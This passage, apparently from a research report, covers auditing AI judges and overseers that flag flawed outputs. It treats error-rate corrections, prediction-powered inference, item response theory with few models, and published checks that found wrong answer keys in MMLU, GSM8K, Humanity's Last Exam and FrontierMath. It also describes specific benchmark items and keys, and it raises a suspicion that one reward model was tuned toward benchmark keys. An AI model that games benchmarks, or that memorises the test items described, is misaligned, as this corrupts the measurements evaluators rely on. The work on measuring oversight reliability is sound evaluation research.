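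The rule is designed to get the best combined answers from a crowd, which is often not the purpose of an audit. Twenty control items are enough to adjust somebody's price estimates, but they leave a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too large to tell a good annotator from a mediocre one. The rule also assumes numerical answers, correct keys and a fixed workload. An AI judge can answer every calibration item without neglecting its other work, so the limit is how many answers the auditor can verify. √ℓ is the number of items for each worker, so the item bank has to be larger if workers come back for more work or share answers.

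### Correcting a count of flawed outputs

The Rogan–Gladen correction also works for an overseer that flags flawed outputs instead of passing good ones. The flags come from both flawed and sound outputs:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Here the detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Solving for the true rate gives

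true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose an overseer flags 20% of 20,000 outputs. On a calibration set, it catches 80 of 100 flawed items and also flags 10 of 100 sound ones. The corrected estimate of the share of outputs that are flawed is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 14.3%. So probably about 1,700 of the 4,000 flagged outputs are sound, and about 570 of the 16,000 it passed are flawed.

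*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of the corrected figure. With t for the true rate, F for the flagged rate, D for the detection rate and A for the false alarm rate, it is

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − t)²A(1 − A)/ms + t²D(1 − D)/mf] / (D − A)²

where n is the number of outputs, ms the number of sound calibration items and mf the number of flawed ones. In the example, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate accounts for 94% of the variance, the detection rate for 5%, and the 20,000 outputs for only 1%. Running the overseer on another 20,000 outputs would therefore achieve almost nothing.

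To calculate the confidence interval, the paper adds one success and one failure to each calibration count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. The 95% interval in the example runs from about 5% to 21%. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 outputs and 200 calibration items, such intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals from uncorrected counts almost never did.

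### Dividing the items between sound and flawed work

If the auditor can afford a fixed number of calibration items, the best split minimises the sum of the two calibration terms. A sum of the form u²/ms + v²/mf is smallest when ms/mf = u/v, so

ms/mf = (1 − t)√(A(1 − A)) / (t√(D(1 − D)))

In the example, this ratio is (6/7 × 0.3) / (1/7 × 0.4), or 4.5 sound items for every flawed one. Out of 200 items, 164 would be sound and 36 flawed. This split gives a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 3.8 for an even split, which would need about 280 items to reach 3.2. Most of the items are sound because sound outputs outnumber flawed ones by six to one, so an error in the false alarm rate affects six times as many outputs as an equal error in the detection rate.

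The auditor doesn't know these rates in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests starting with a pilot of about ten items of each kind and then applying a simpler rule:

ms/mf ≈ ((1 − F)/F) × √(A/(1 − D))

This assumes that the overseer is nearly perfect. For the overseer in the example, it gives 2.8 sound items per flawed one, while the best split is 4.5. The difference raises the standard error by less than 2%, so a rough guess at the split is good enough.

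An auditor who is mainly worried about missed flaws should choose a different split. With only 36 flawed items, a measured detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true figure could easily be 67% or 93%. The quantity that matters here is the share of all outputs that are flawed and get past the overseer, t(1 − D), which is 2.9% in the example. Repeating the derivation for this quantity (an original calculation) gives

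ms/mf = (1 − D)(1 − t)√(A(1 − A)) / (t(1 − A)√(D(1 − D)))

With the example's numbers, the best split is one to one. Its standard error is 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 for the split of 164 and 36. To learn which kinds of flaw the overseer misses, the auditor would want even more of the items to be flawed, but human reviewers may behave differently when flaws are much more common than in their usual work.

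The correction becomes almost useless when flaws are rare, unless false alarms are very rare too. If 1% of outputs are flawed, the same overseer flags 10.7% of outputs, and more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. Even with the best split of 200 items, the standard error is 3.0 points, three times the rate the auditor is trying to measure. If the calibration set happened to show a false alarm rate of 11%, the corrected estimate would be negative. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds limits on a judge's detection and false alarm rates into the estimation, which helps only if the auditor has good grounds for those limits.

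### Verifying a random sample instead

An auditor who can verify 200 answers could verify 200 random outputs and ignore the overseer. In the example with 14.3% flawed outputs, this gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which is smaller than the correction achieves with any split. The correction is worth using mainly because the auditor can use the same items again next month.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the conditions under which the correction is more precise than human checking alone, assuming an unlimited supply of AI judgements. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs needs an accuracy of at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are bad. If one output in seven is bad, it needs about 91%. None of the seven AI judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses, met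 the conditions. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer, and GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, combines a verified random sample with the overseer's flags on everything else:

estimate = flagged rate in the unchecked outputs − (flagged rate in the sample − true rate in the sample)

Suppose the auditor verifies 210 random outputs and finds 30 flawed, while the overseer flagged 42 of the same 210. The overseer overcounted by 12 in 210, or 5.7 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 20% flagged rate in the remaining outputs gives 14.3% again, without the auditor having to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

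PPI++ adds a weight λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the overseer:

estimate = true rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the unchecked outputs − flagged rate in the sample)

If λ is 0, the overseer's flags have no effect, and if λ is 1 the formula reduces to ordinary PPI. Any weight fixed in advance gives the right answer on average, so the auditor can choose the one with the lowest variance. With m verified outputs and n unchecked ones, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the best weight, which in the notation used here is

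λ = (n/(n + m)) × t(D − F) / (F(1 − F))

For the example it is 0.53. The table applies the published variance formulas to the example, with 200 verified items and 20,000 unchecked outputs.

| Method | Verified items | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction, even split | 100 sound, 100 flawed | 3.8 |
| Error-rate correction, best split | 164 sound, 36 flawed | 3.2 |
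| Human checking alone | 200 random outputs | 2.5 |
| PPI | 200 random outputs | 2.4 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 200 random outputs | 2.0 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that when the verified items are chosen at random, PPI always has lower variance in large samples than the error-rate correction. For yes/no outcomes, PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

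In practice the auditor must estimate the weight from the same small sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides software that stabilises the weight when labels are few and reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and human ones, is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. The overseer in the example catches 80% of flaws but has a ρ² of only 0.375. With PPI++, its flags make 200 human labels as informative as about 320 would be alone, a useful but modest gain.

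Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias in favour of one system looks statistically significant.

Suppose the auditor applied PPI to the hand-built set of 100 flawed and 100 sound items, which is not a random sample. The overseer flagged 90 of the 200 items, or 45%, while 50% were flawed, so PPI would add 5 points to the flagged rate and give an estimate of 25% instead of 14.3%. The error-rate correction avoids this problem because it doesn't use the share of flawed items in the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested both methods in simulations where 50% of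 test outputs were correct and the share of correct outputs in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased across that range. A permanent calibration set therefore calls for the error-rate correction, while an auditor who can verify a fresh random sample each time will usually do better with PPI++.

The correction also works for graded outputs, but it needs a table of how often outputs with each true grade receive each possible grade. In the same paper, a simulated judge sorted 1,000 papers into six grades, with 200 more used for calibration. The judge graded 312 papers "weak accept", when the true number was 250. The correction reduced the count to about 265 but raised its standard error from 2.4 to 11.8 papers. If some grades are rare, it may be better to merge categories before applying the correction.

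### Error rates that do not carry over

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, to check whether a judge's error rates are stable enough for an auditor to reuse a calibration set. J is the denominator of the correction, and it has the same value whether the judge is looking for good outputs or bad ones. The overseer in the example has a J of 0.7.

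On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, the AI judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it marked answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it marked answers by Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the figures were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. Using one set of error rates for both models in the biology case study led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In the paper's simulations of two models with a true gap of five points, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one when the judge's J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other.

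The paper recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval before sharing any calibration data. If the interval for the difference in J between models excludes zero, the auditor shouldn't share the data. If it includes zero, the sample may still be too small to show a difference. This check requires some of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

Planted flaws create the same problem if they are easier to catch than natural ones. Suppose the overseer in the example catches 80% of planted flaws but only 60% of natural ones. The true flaw rate is then 20%, not 14.3%, and the share of outputs with a missed flaw is 8%, not 2.9%.

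### Respondents for estimating item parameters

To match items to a respondent's ability, the auditor needs to know how difficult the items are, and usually has to estimate this from other respondents' answers. One response gives as much information about the item's difficulty as about the respondent's ability. Suppose the auditor already knew everyone's ability, and the item had a discrimination of 1. With 30 respondents whose ability exactly matched the item's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty estimate would be 0.37, and with 500 it would be 0.09. If all 30 were instead two units above the item's difficulty, the standard error would be 0.56. Answers from a group of similar, strong models therefore give little information about easy items. Real errors are larger, because the auditor also has to estimate the abilities and the discrimination from the same answers.

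For human tests, *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) treats 500 people as a realistic minimum for fitting an extended two-parameter model that also uses response times. AI datasets usually have far fewer respondents. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which describes a shared repository of evaluation results, estimates item difficulty from 55 models' answers to 350 items from JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, and from 69 models' answers to 198 difficult science questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* fits four parameters per item for 41,871 items using only 12 models. One of the larger collections, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, has 192 models and more than 5,000 questions.

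Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested whether item response theory works with data of this shape. They took item parameters and distributions of model ability from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three common item response models, and tried to recover the values they had put in. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they compared four estimation tools:

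- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over the possible abilities of the respondents and finds the item parameters that make the observed answers most likely.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of plausible parameter values and uses their spread as the measure of uncertainty.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler distribution that a computer can fit quickly.
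- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* uses, trains a neural network to produce the abilities and item parameters.

The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The methods that scale could give unreliable item parameters, and even unreliable rankings of models, when there were few models or when their abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Skewed and clustered distributions are common in AI, where many models come from a few developers and have similar scores. An auditor with a big item bank and few models may therefore have to use the software most likely to give wrong estimates, because no other software can handle the data.

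Adding respondents doesn't remove every error in item estimates. In *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, doubling the sample reduced the typical error in estimated discrimination from 0.85 to 0.73 for very steep items (discrimination between 3 and 4), but the estimates were still 0.57 too low on average. The likely cause was a numerical approximation in the fitting method, which a larger sample can't correct.

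Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues, who found that 30 respondents are too few to recover item parameters well. They recommend that users check recovery on data like their own. To do this, the auditor fits the model to the real answers, treats the fitted values as the truth, simulates new answers from the same number of respondents and fits the model again. If the second set of difficulties is far from the first, the real estimates are probably at least as inaccurate.

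Bulut ran such a check with 160 simulated leaderboards of coding agents. Each agent pairs a language model with a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and prompts. With about 27 or 54 agents per leaderboard, estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This result is compatible with the warning about 30 respondents because Bulut's model has no discrimination parameter to estimate. The true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5, so a correlation of 0.96 still leaves a typical error of about 0.4 units. That is accurate enough to sort tasks into easy, medium and hard, but hardly enough to detect a small change in one item's difficulty.

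Bulut's real data have complications that a simulation can easily leave out. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 27 were not solved by any agent, so the data show only that these tasks were too hard for these agents. The 166 runs involve 111 models, and 39 of the runs share one scaffold, so the runs are not independent respondents. If related models make the same mistakes, an item can look difficult only because one family of models fails it. A simulation that draws every respondent independently will make the estimates look more precise than they are.

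Simulating from a fitted model also can't show whether the model is right. If the items measure two skills but the auditor fits a model with one ability, the simulated data will contain only one ability, and the check will pass. It will also pass if a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, because the simulation takes the difficulties estimated with those keys as the true ones. Finding either fault requires real responses, and finding wrong keys also requires someone who can work out the correct answers.

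With few respondents, simpler models and statistics are safer. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that a two-parameter model fitted the answers better than a Rasch model, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995, so the extra parameter barely affected the ranking of agents. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the simpler statistics of classical test theory to 66 AI models on one benchmark and 72 on another. They suggest looking for items on which success correlates weakly or negatively with performance on the rest of the benchmark.

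Even this check produces false alarms in small samples. If an item's true correlation with the rest of the test is 0.2, its measured correlation will be negative about 5% of the time with 66 models and about 27% of the time with 12. In a bank of 500 such items, the check would wrongly flag roughly 27 with 66 models and 135 with 12. An auditor should therefore have someone read the flagged items before removing any.

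## What checks of published answer keys have found

The formulas in the previous sections assume that the answer key's error rate is known. To find it, somebody has to work out the answers again. Researchers have done this mostly for benchmarks, the published question sets developers use to compare AI models.

In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. In 2024 Gema and colleagues began re-annotating MMLU, a 2020 collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Their corrected sample, MMLU-Redux, covers 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys. The rate reached 57% in virology, so the average is a poor guide to any one subject.

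### Checks since 2025

Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised benchmarks that strong models had nearly mastered, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They looked for faults among the questions on which models' answers varied. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used the resulting labels for 997 GSM8K questions and counted 88 (8.8%) as invalid because the question was ambiguous or the key was wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the share at about 5%. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it. This fits the earlier calculation that wrong keys lower strong models' scores the most.

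Truong and colleagues then looked for faults in nine benchmarks using only the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their argument starts from the usual practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total holds all the information that the answers give about ability, the Rasch model must be true, and every item's chance of success, P, must rise with ability. Writing X for a model's result on an item (1 for success, 0 for failure), it follows that for any two items j and k

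Cov(Xj, Xk) = Cov(Pj(θ), Pk(θ)) ≥ 0

Models that succeed on one item should tend to succeed on the others. If an item's results correlate negatively with the rest, the item is probably flawed. However, if a benchmark measures several skills, a sound item can also have negative correlations when it draws on a different skill from most of the others.

For each benchmark, human reviewers read the 50 items with the most suspicious correlations. Two licensed medical professionals read the medical questions, and a native speaker read the Thai ones. For five other MMLU subjects, the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia. In the worst benchmark, 84% of the 50 items had a real flaw. The reviewers read only the items most likely to be faulty, so this isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. In GSM8K, the reviewers found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed,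 but they also counted scoring faults, which the earlier check had left out.

Scoring faults can be far more common than wrong keys. Truong and colleagues examined the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid. In roughly 28 of these, the question and key were sound, but the scoring program rejected correct answers formatted differently from the key, such as "$7.00" instead of "$7". An auditor who sees a strong respondent fail an easy item should therefore check the scoring program before blaming the respondent or the key.

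Checks of much harder benchmarks have found much higher error rates. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, because models already scored above 90% on MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, used one of its agents and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and that the remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

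Scale AI then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as wrong. Part of the gap between the two checks therefore comes from how many experts must object. Neither figure applies to the whole exam, since mathematics makes up about 41% of it and FutureHouse checked only chemistry and biology. The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes HLE-Diamond in its overall index of model ability.

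How the makers chose questions probably explains many of the errors. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a wrong key makes a correct answer look like a failure. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models fail 20% of the rest. If every question with a wrong key passes the filter, then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%, of accepted questions have wrong keys. A later review could have caught them, but reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

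FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, shows that expert authors and expert vetting don't guarantee a sound key either. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, after a human review, the group had corrected or removed 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It changed problem statements as well as answers, so the share of wrong keys may be lower.

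### How Land and Bikel look for wrong keys

Re-solving 20,000 items by hand is rarely practical, so Land and Bikel use AI models' answers to decide which items a person should read first. They collected answers to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Four benchmarks test AI judges and reward models on choosing the best of several responses. The other three are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH (competition problems).

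They first excluded 1,822 items that could provide little information. Every generative model gave the same answer on 1,685 of these, and the most common answer on the other 137 was invalid or tied. That left 19,164 items for the four-parameter curve.

They then fitted the curve in two stages, so that wrong keys would not distort the ability scale. In the first stage, they used only the 16,300 items on which success had a correlation above 0.2 with success on similar items. They set the curve's floor at the chance of guessing right and its ceiling at 1, and estimated each model's ability. In the second stage, they held those abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to every item, including those they had left out of the first stage.

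A low fitted ceiling is one sign of a wrong key. But the ceiling alone was a poor way to rank items by how suspect they were, because most fitted ceilings were very close to 1 and 151 were very close to 0.

Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. With a ceiling of 1, the chance of agreeing with the key rises with ability, as it should when the key is right. With a ceiling of 0, the chance falls towards zero as ability rises, so strong models increasingly choose another answer. The item's score is

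Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling 0) − ℓ(ceiling 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits the answers. A positive score means that the falling curve fits better. With 114 models, a score of 0.1 means that the observed answers are about 90,000 times as likely under the falling curve as under the rising one. That ratio overstates the evidence, because related models are not independent respondents.

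The score was positive for 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. The table compares this method with simpler ones. The first two columns show the share of each method's most suspicious items that had wrong keys, leaving out ambiguous items. The last column covers the 874 most suspicious items and counts ambiguous ones as faulty too.

| Method | Top 100 | Top 200 | Top 874, wrong or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
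| Forced ceilings | 98.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement of the ten strongest models with the key | 89.0% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Low fitted ceiling | 95.0% | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| Disagreement of all models with the key | 80.0% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

Checking where the ten strongest models disagree with the key works nearly as well as the forced-ceiling method, with a difference of seven items in the top 200. The forced-ceiling method also needs a large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models, but fell to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Counting disagreements reached 75% with seven models, so an auditor with only a few models is better off using that method.

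The method missed a little under half of the faulty items. About 81% of the 874 flagged items, or roughly 710, were wrong or ambiguous. So were 3% of the other 18,290, or about 550. An auditor who fixed every flagged item would still have a bank with a fault rate of about 3%.

### Errors that strong models share

One objection to this method is that it assumes strong models are right when they disagree with the key. The labels that Land and Bikel used to measure its precision also came largely from a model, GPT-5.4, which read arguments from models on both sides and decided whether the key was wrong. If strong models make the same mistake, they will disagree with a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may well label the key wrong. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without GPT-5.4's own answers and got almost the same ranking, but this doesn't rule out a mistake that the other models also make.

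They also assumed that every GPQA key was correct, because only specialists could check them. This hardly affects the headline figure, since only one GPQA item was in the top 200. The bigger problem is that GPQA was the only one of the seven benchmarks whose questions need an expert to check, so the method has had little testing on the items where an auditor would most need it. Six of the 165 GPQA items had positive scores. Land and Bikel suggest that weak models guess at random on expert questions while stronger ones choose a plausible wrong answer, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong key.

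The method can't find errors that every model shares with the key. The models gave unanimous answers on 1,685 items and agreed with the key on all but 27 of them, and Land and Bikel dropped these items before fitting. Most of the keys the models agreed with are probably right. But if whoever wrote the key made a common mistake that every model also makes, the item looks like an easy one with a correct key.

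Land and Bikel answer the worry about relabelling by saying that a high score sends an item to human review and does not replace its key. They read every item with a score above 0.05 themselves, except those from GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real faults but sometimes accepted a key when the item had no single best answer. To find errors in items that are never flagged, the auditor needs people to re-solve a random sample of unflagged items, including some on which all the models agree with the key.

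Somebody should read the items that all models fail, because their keys may be wrong. Of the 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the key, Land and Bikel judged 22 to have wrong keys and found no single best answer for the other five, so none of the 27 was simply too hard. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, found that all 29 models they tested missed 85 of 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and took this as a sign of extreme difficulty. Difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, because if 29 models guessed independently on a question with five options, all of them would miss it only about once in 650 times. The models must have favoured particular wrong answers, or right answers that the key marks as wrong.

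An auditor could keep a few items with known wrong keys as a trap, since a respondent that reproduces many of the mistakes has probably learned from the keys. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged keys, against 38% for its peer reward models. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly, to do well on these benchmarks. An auditor can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right.

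### Whether harder items have worse keys

Humanity's Last Exam has a much higher error rate than GSM8K, but the two differ in much more than difficulty. Comparing easier and harder items within one benchmark is a fairer way to test whether hard items have worse keys. The FrontierMath figures in the table are the shares of problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed, as listed by tier on systems-analysis.ru. The other figures are the shares that Land and Bikel's method flagged, so they are only a rough guide to the error rate.

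| Benchmark | Easier items | Harder items | What makes the harder items hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 43% (Tiers 1–3) | 38% (Tier 4) | More advanced mathematics |
| MATH | 0.7% (level 1) | 0.2% (level 5) | Harder competition problems |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 2% | 3% | Better answer is plain, worse one is formatted |
| RM-Bench, code | 10% | 12% | Same |
| RM-Bench, safety | 6% | 5% | Same |
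| RM-Bench, chat | 15% | 32% | Same |

On FrontierMath and MATH, where the harder items contain harder mathematics, faults were no more common at the hardest level. The difference in fault rates on FrontierMath could easily be due to chance, because Tier 4 had only 50 problems. Faults in the hardest problems may be more difficult to repair, though, since Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4, compared with five of the 300 in the lower tiers.

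The chat items in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, were the clear exception. To test whether a reward model prefers style to substance, RM-Bench's developers created hard items by pairing a very short version of the better response with a long, nicely formatted version of the worse one. However, shortening the better response sometimes removed what the user had asked for. One user wanted a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The "better" response only restated the task in a sentence, while the "worse" one contained working code, so the key was wrong.

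Truong and colleagues checked five MMLU subjects against public sources and found that key errors were more common on questions with complex computation or technical reasoning. But some faults were unrelated to the reasoning. A few questions referred to information in an earlier question that the benchmark didn't include. In others, someone had cut the answer options from five to four and removed the correct one.

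Hard items don't always have worse keys. The error rate seems to depend more on how the item's author made it hard and on whether anyone solved it again. Auditors should expect many wrong keys if they pick questions because strong models fail them, as was done for Humanity's Last Exam, but not if they pick harder problems from a source with reliable answers.

Some of the measured error rates in answer keys are low enough that hard items are still worth using. MMLU's 6.5% is below the 9% at which a matched two-choice item loses its advantage over one that is two units too easy. The 18% to 30% found in Humanity's Last Exam is at or above the limit of about 18% for yes/no items, but below the limit of about 41% for open-ended items, which make up about three quarters of the exam. Those limits apply only if the auditor knows the error rate and corrects for it.

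### Items with no single right answer

Researchers disagree about how to treat items on which competent people give different answers. Vendrow and colleagues count ambiguous questions as invalid, as do Truong and colleagues. Land and Bikel accept that such items may be useful for training, where errors can average out over many examples, but consider them poor benchmark items because a benchmark treats each label as the truth when it ranks models. One of their examples is a choice between two recipes for an Indonesian chicken dish. One response describes the dish more accurately and the other has the more authentic recipe, so any key would be arbitrary.

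Other researchers regard disagreement as information. Aroyo and Welty, in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), called it a myth that every example has one correct interpretation, and argued that disagreement among annotators can show that a case is vague or fits the categories badly. Plank similarly argued in 2022 against treating all variation in labels as noise. On this view, a bank of only unanimous items is too easy and doesn't represent the work. If a fifth of an AI judge's real cases depend on interpretation, as in FutureHouse's check, an audit that leaves them out can't show how the judge handles them.

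Both sides have a point, partly because they are often discussing different items. Some ambiguity comes from bad writing. One GSM8K problem gives the price of the first paid hour of a carriage ride as $15 and adds that "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour costs $30, and $105 if the price doubles each hour. The auditor can fix this by rewriting the sentence. Epoch AI likewise corrected most of the faulty FrontierMath problems, fixing 135 and removing 12.

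Other items stay contested even when the wording is clear and experts have all the relevant information. These belong in the bank if they resemble the respondent's real work, but the auditor shouldn't score them against a single key. Suppose six out of ten experts prefer response A and four prefer B. If the key is A, a respondent who judges like a typical expert will be marked wrong 40% of the time. It is better to record how the experts split and check whether the respondent's answers, or its stated confidence, show a similar split over many such items. The auditor can report this result separately from accuracy. However, a reliable estimate of the split needs many more experts per item than a single key does.

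### How far to trust a key

Many wrong keys result from the procedure used to produce them, so an auditor can judge how far to trust a key by how it was produced. The grading below is a proposal based on the checks above, not a published standard.

| How the key was established | What checks have found | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| A program proved the answer | The main risk is a badly stated problem | Have someone check the statement, then use the item at any difficulty |
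| Two experts solved the item independently | Land and Bikel's method flagged 4% of GPQA Diamond | Use the item and review any flags |
| One expert wrote the key and others read it | 18% to 30% wrong in part of Humanity's Last Exam, 42% of FrontierMath changed | Get a second expert to solve the item first |
| A rule, a software test or an AI model assigned the key | Flags on 10% to 12% of RM-Bench code items and up to 32% of its chat items | Have a person read every item |
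| Someone copied the key from another dataset | Flags on 14% of JudgeBench knowledge items | Find the original source and check that nothing changed in copying |
| Informed experts still disagree | A fifth of the answers FutureHouse checked depended on interpretation | Record the split and don't score the item as right or wrong |

A formal proof deserves the highest grade, but only for the problem as written in the proof language. Epoch AI uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, for a set of 68 open mathematics problems. It had AI translate 18 of the problem statements into Lean and warns that the translations may contain errors. Software tests deserve less trust than proofs because they check only certain cases. In one RM-Bench item, the supposedly correct JavaScript function returned one number instead of the two the user had asked for.

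A copied key should never get a higher grade than the original. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls along a curve. The textbook answer was 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro, another benchmark, turned the problem into a multiple-choice question with the wrong key, 198.7 metres, and JudgeBench copied it. Checking JudgeBench's key against the original problem would have exposed the error, but checking it against MMLU-Pro would not, because the two keys match.

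Before relying on a grade, the auditor should check a random sample of its keys, including keys to items that no method has flagged. Experts should solve the sampled items without seeing the keys. If 32 randomly chosen keys are all correct, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 9% of the keys in that grade are wrong. That limit is good enough for two-choice items matched to the respondent's ability. Getting it below 5% takes about 60 keys without an error.

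## Experiments with items whose answers are known by construction

Checking answer keys by solving the items again is slow and often needs experts. The alternative is to build items whose answers are certain from the start. This works because an item can be much easier to make than to answer. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product is very hard.

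### Ways to make an answer certain

| Method | What it guarantees | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Plant one error in verified work | The work has a flaw in a known place | Whether the flaw resembles real ones |
| Build a problem backwards from its solution | The chosen solution works | Whether other solutions also work, and whether the problem resembles real tasks |
| Run the work, or have a computer check a proof | The work passes or fails a stated test | Whether the test captures what the user wanted |
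| Wait for events to settle the question | Nobody could look up the answer beforehand | Luck, since a sensible forecast can turn out wrong |
| Give the auditor information that the respondent lacks | The auditor can look up the answer | How the respondent would do with the same information |

A planted error is a reliable test only if the rest of the work is sound. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark of security flaws inserted into GitHub code that was assumed to have none. If a model finds a real flaw that was already there, the scoring counts it as a false alarm. An auditor should therefore review a respondent's apparent false alarms before marking them wrong.

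Running code to establish whether it is correct can also give a misleading answer. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI models to review code for computer hardware without running it. Each of 120 designs came in a correct version, which had passed a simulated test, and a faulty one, which had failed it. On inspection, six of the "faulty" versions did exactly what the correct ones did and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to miss, so Mahmud removed them. The only remaining design that all 12 models misjudged had a specification that didn't match its supposedly correct code.

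Answers that emerge later are safe to use only if respondents can't look them up. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested AI review systems on withdrawn scientific papers, using the withdrawal notices as the answer key. They switched off their own system's literature search for this test because it might have found the notices online.

### Matched pairs of sound and flawed work

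*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes testing an AI system on a verified case and on copies that each contain one change. In a small demonstration, the verified case was a set of student laboratory results for making adipic acid. The five changes were too much product, the wrong melting point, too little oxidant, litres instead of millilitres, and a misread infrared signal.

Lavinda gave each version to the free tier of ChatGPT in a separate conversation. She first asked for a routine evaluation, then said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT caught three of the five errors at the first request and all five at the second and third.

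One of the two errors ChatGPT missed at first was the change of units. It used 2.75 litres of the starting material, treated another ingredient as the one that ran out first, and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. When challenged, it identified the wrong unit but kept the 51.2% instead of the correct 55.5%. An auditor who scored only detection would have missed the wrong result. On the verified case, ChatGPT kept its correct calculation throughout but raised some speculative doubts when challenged.

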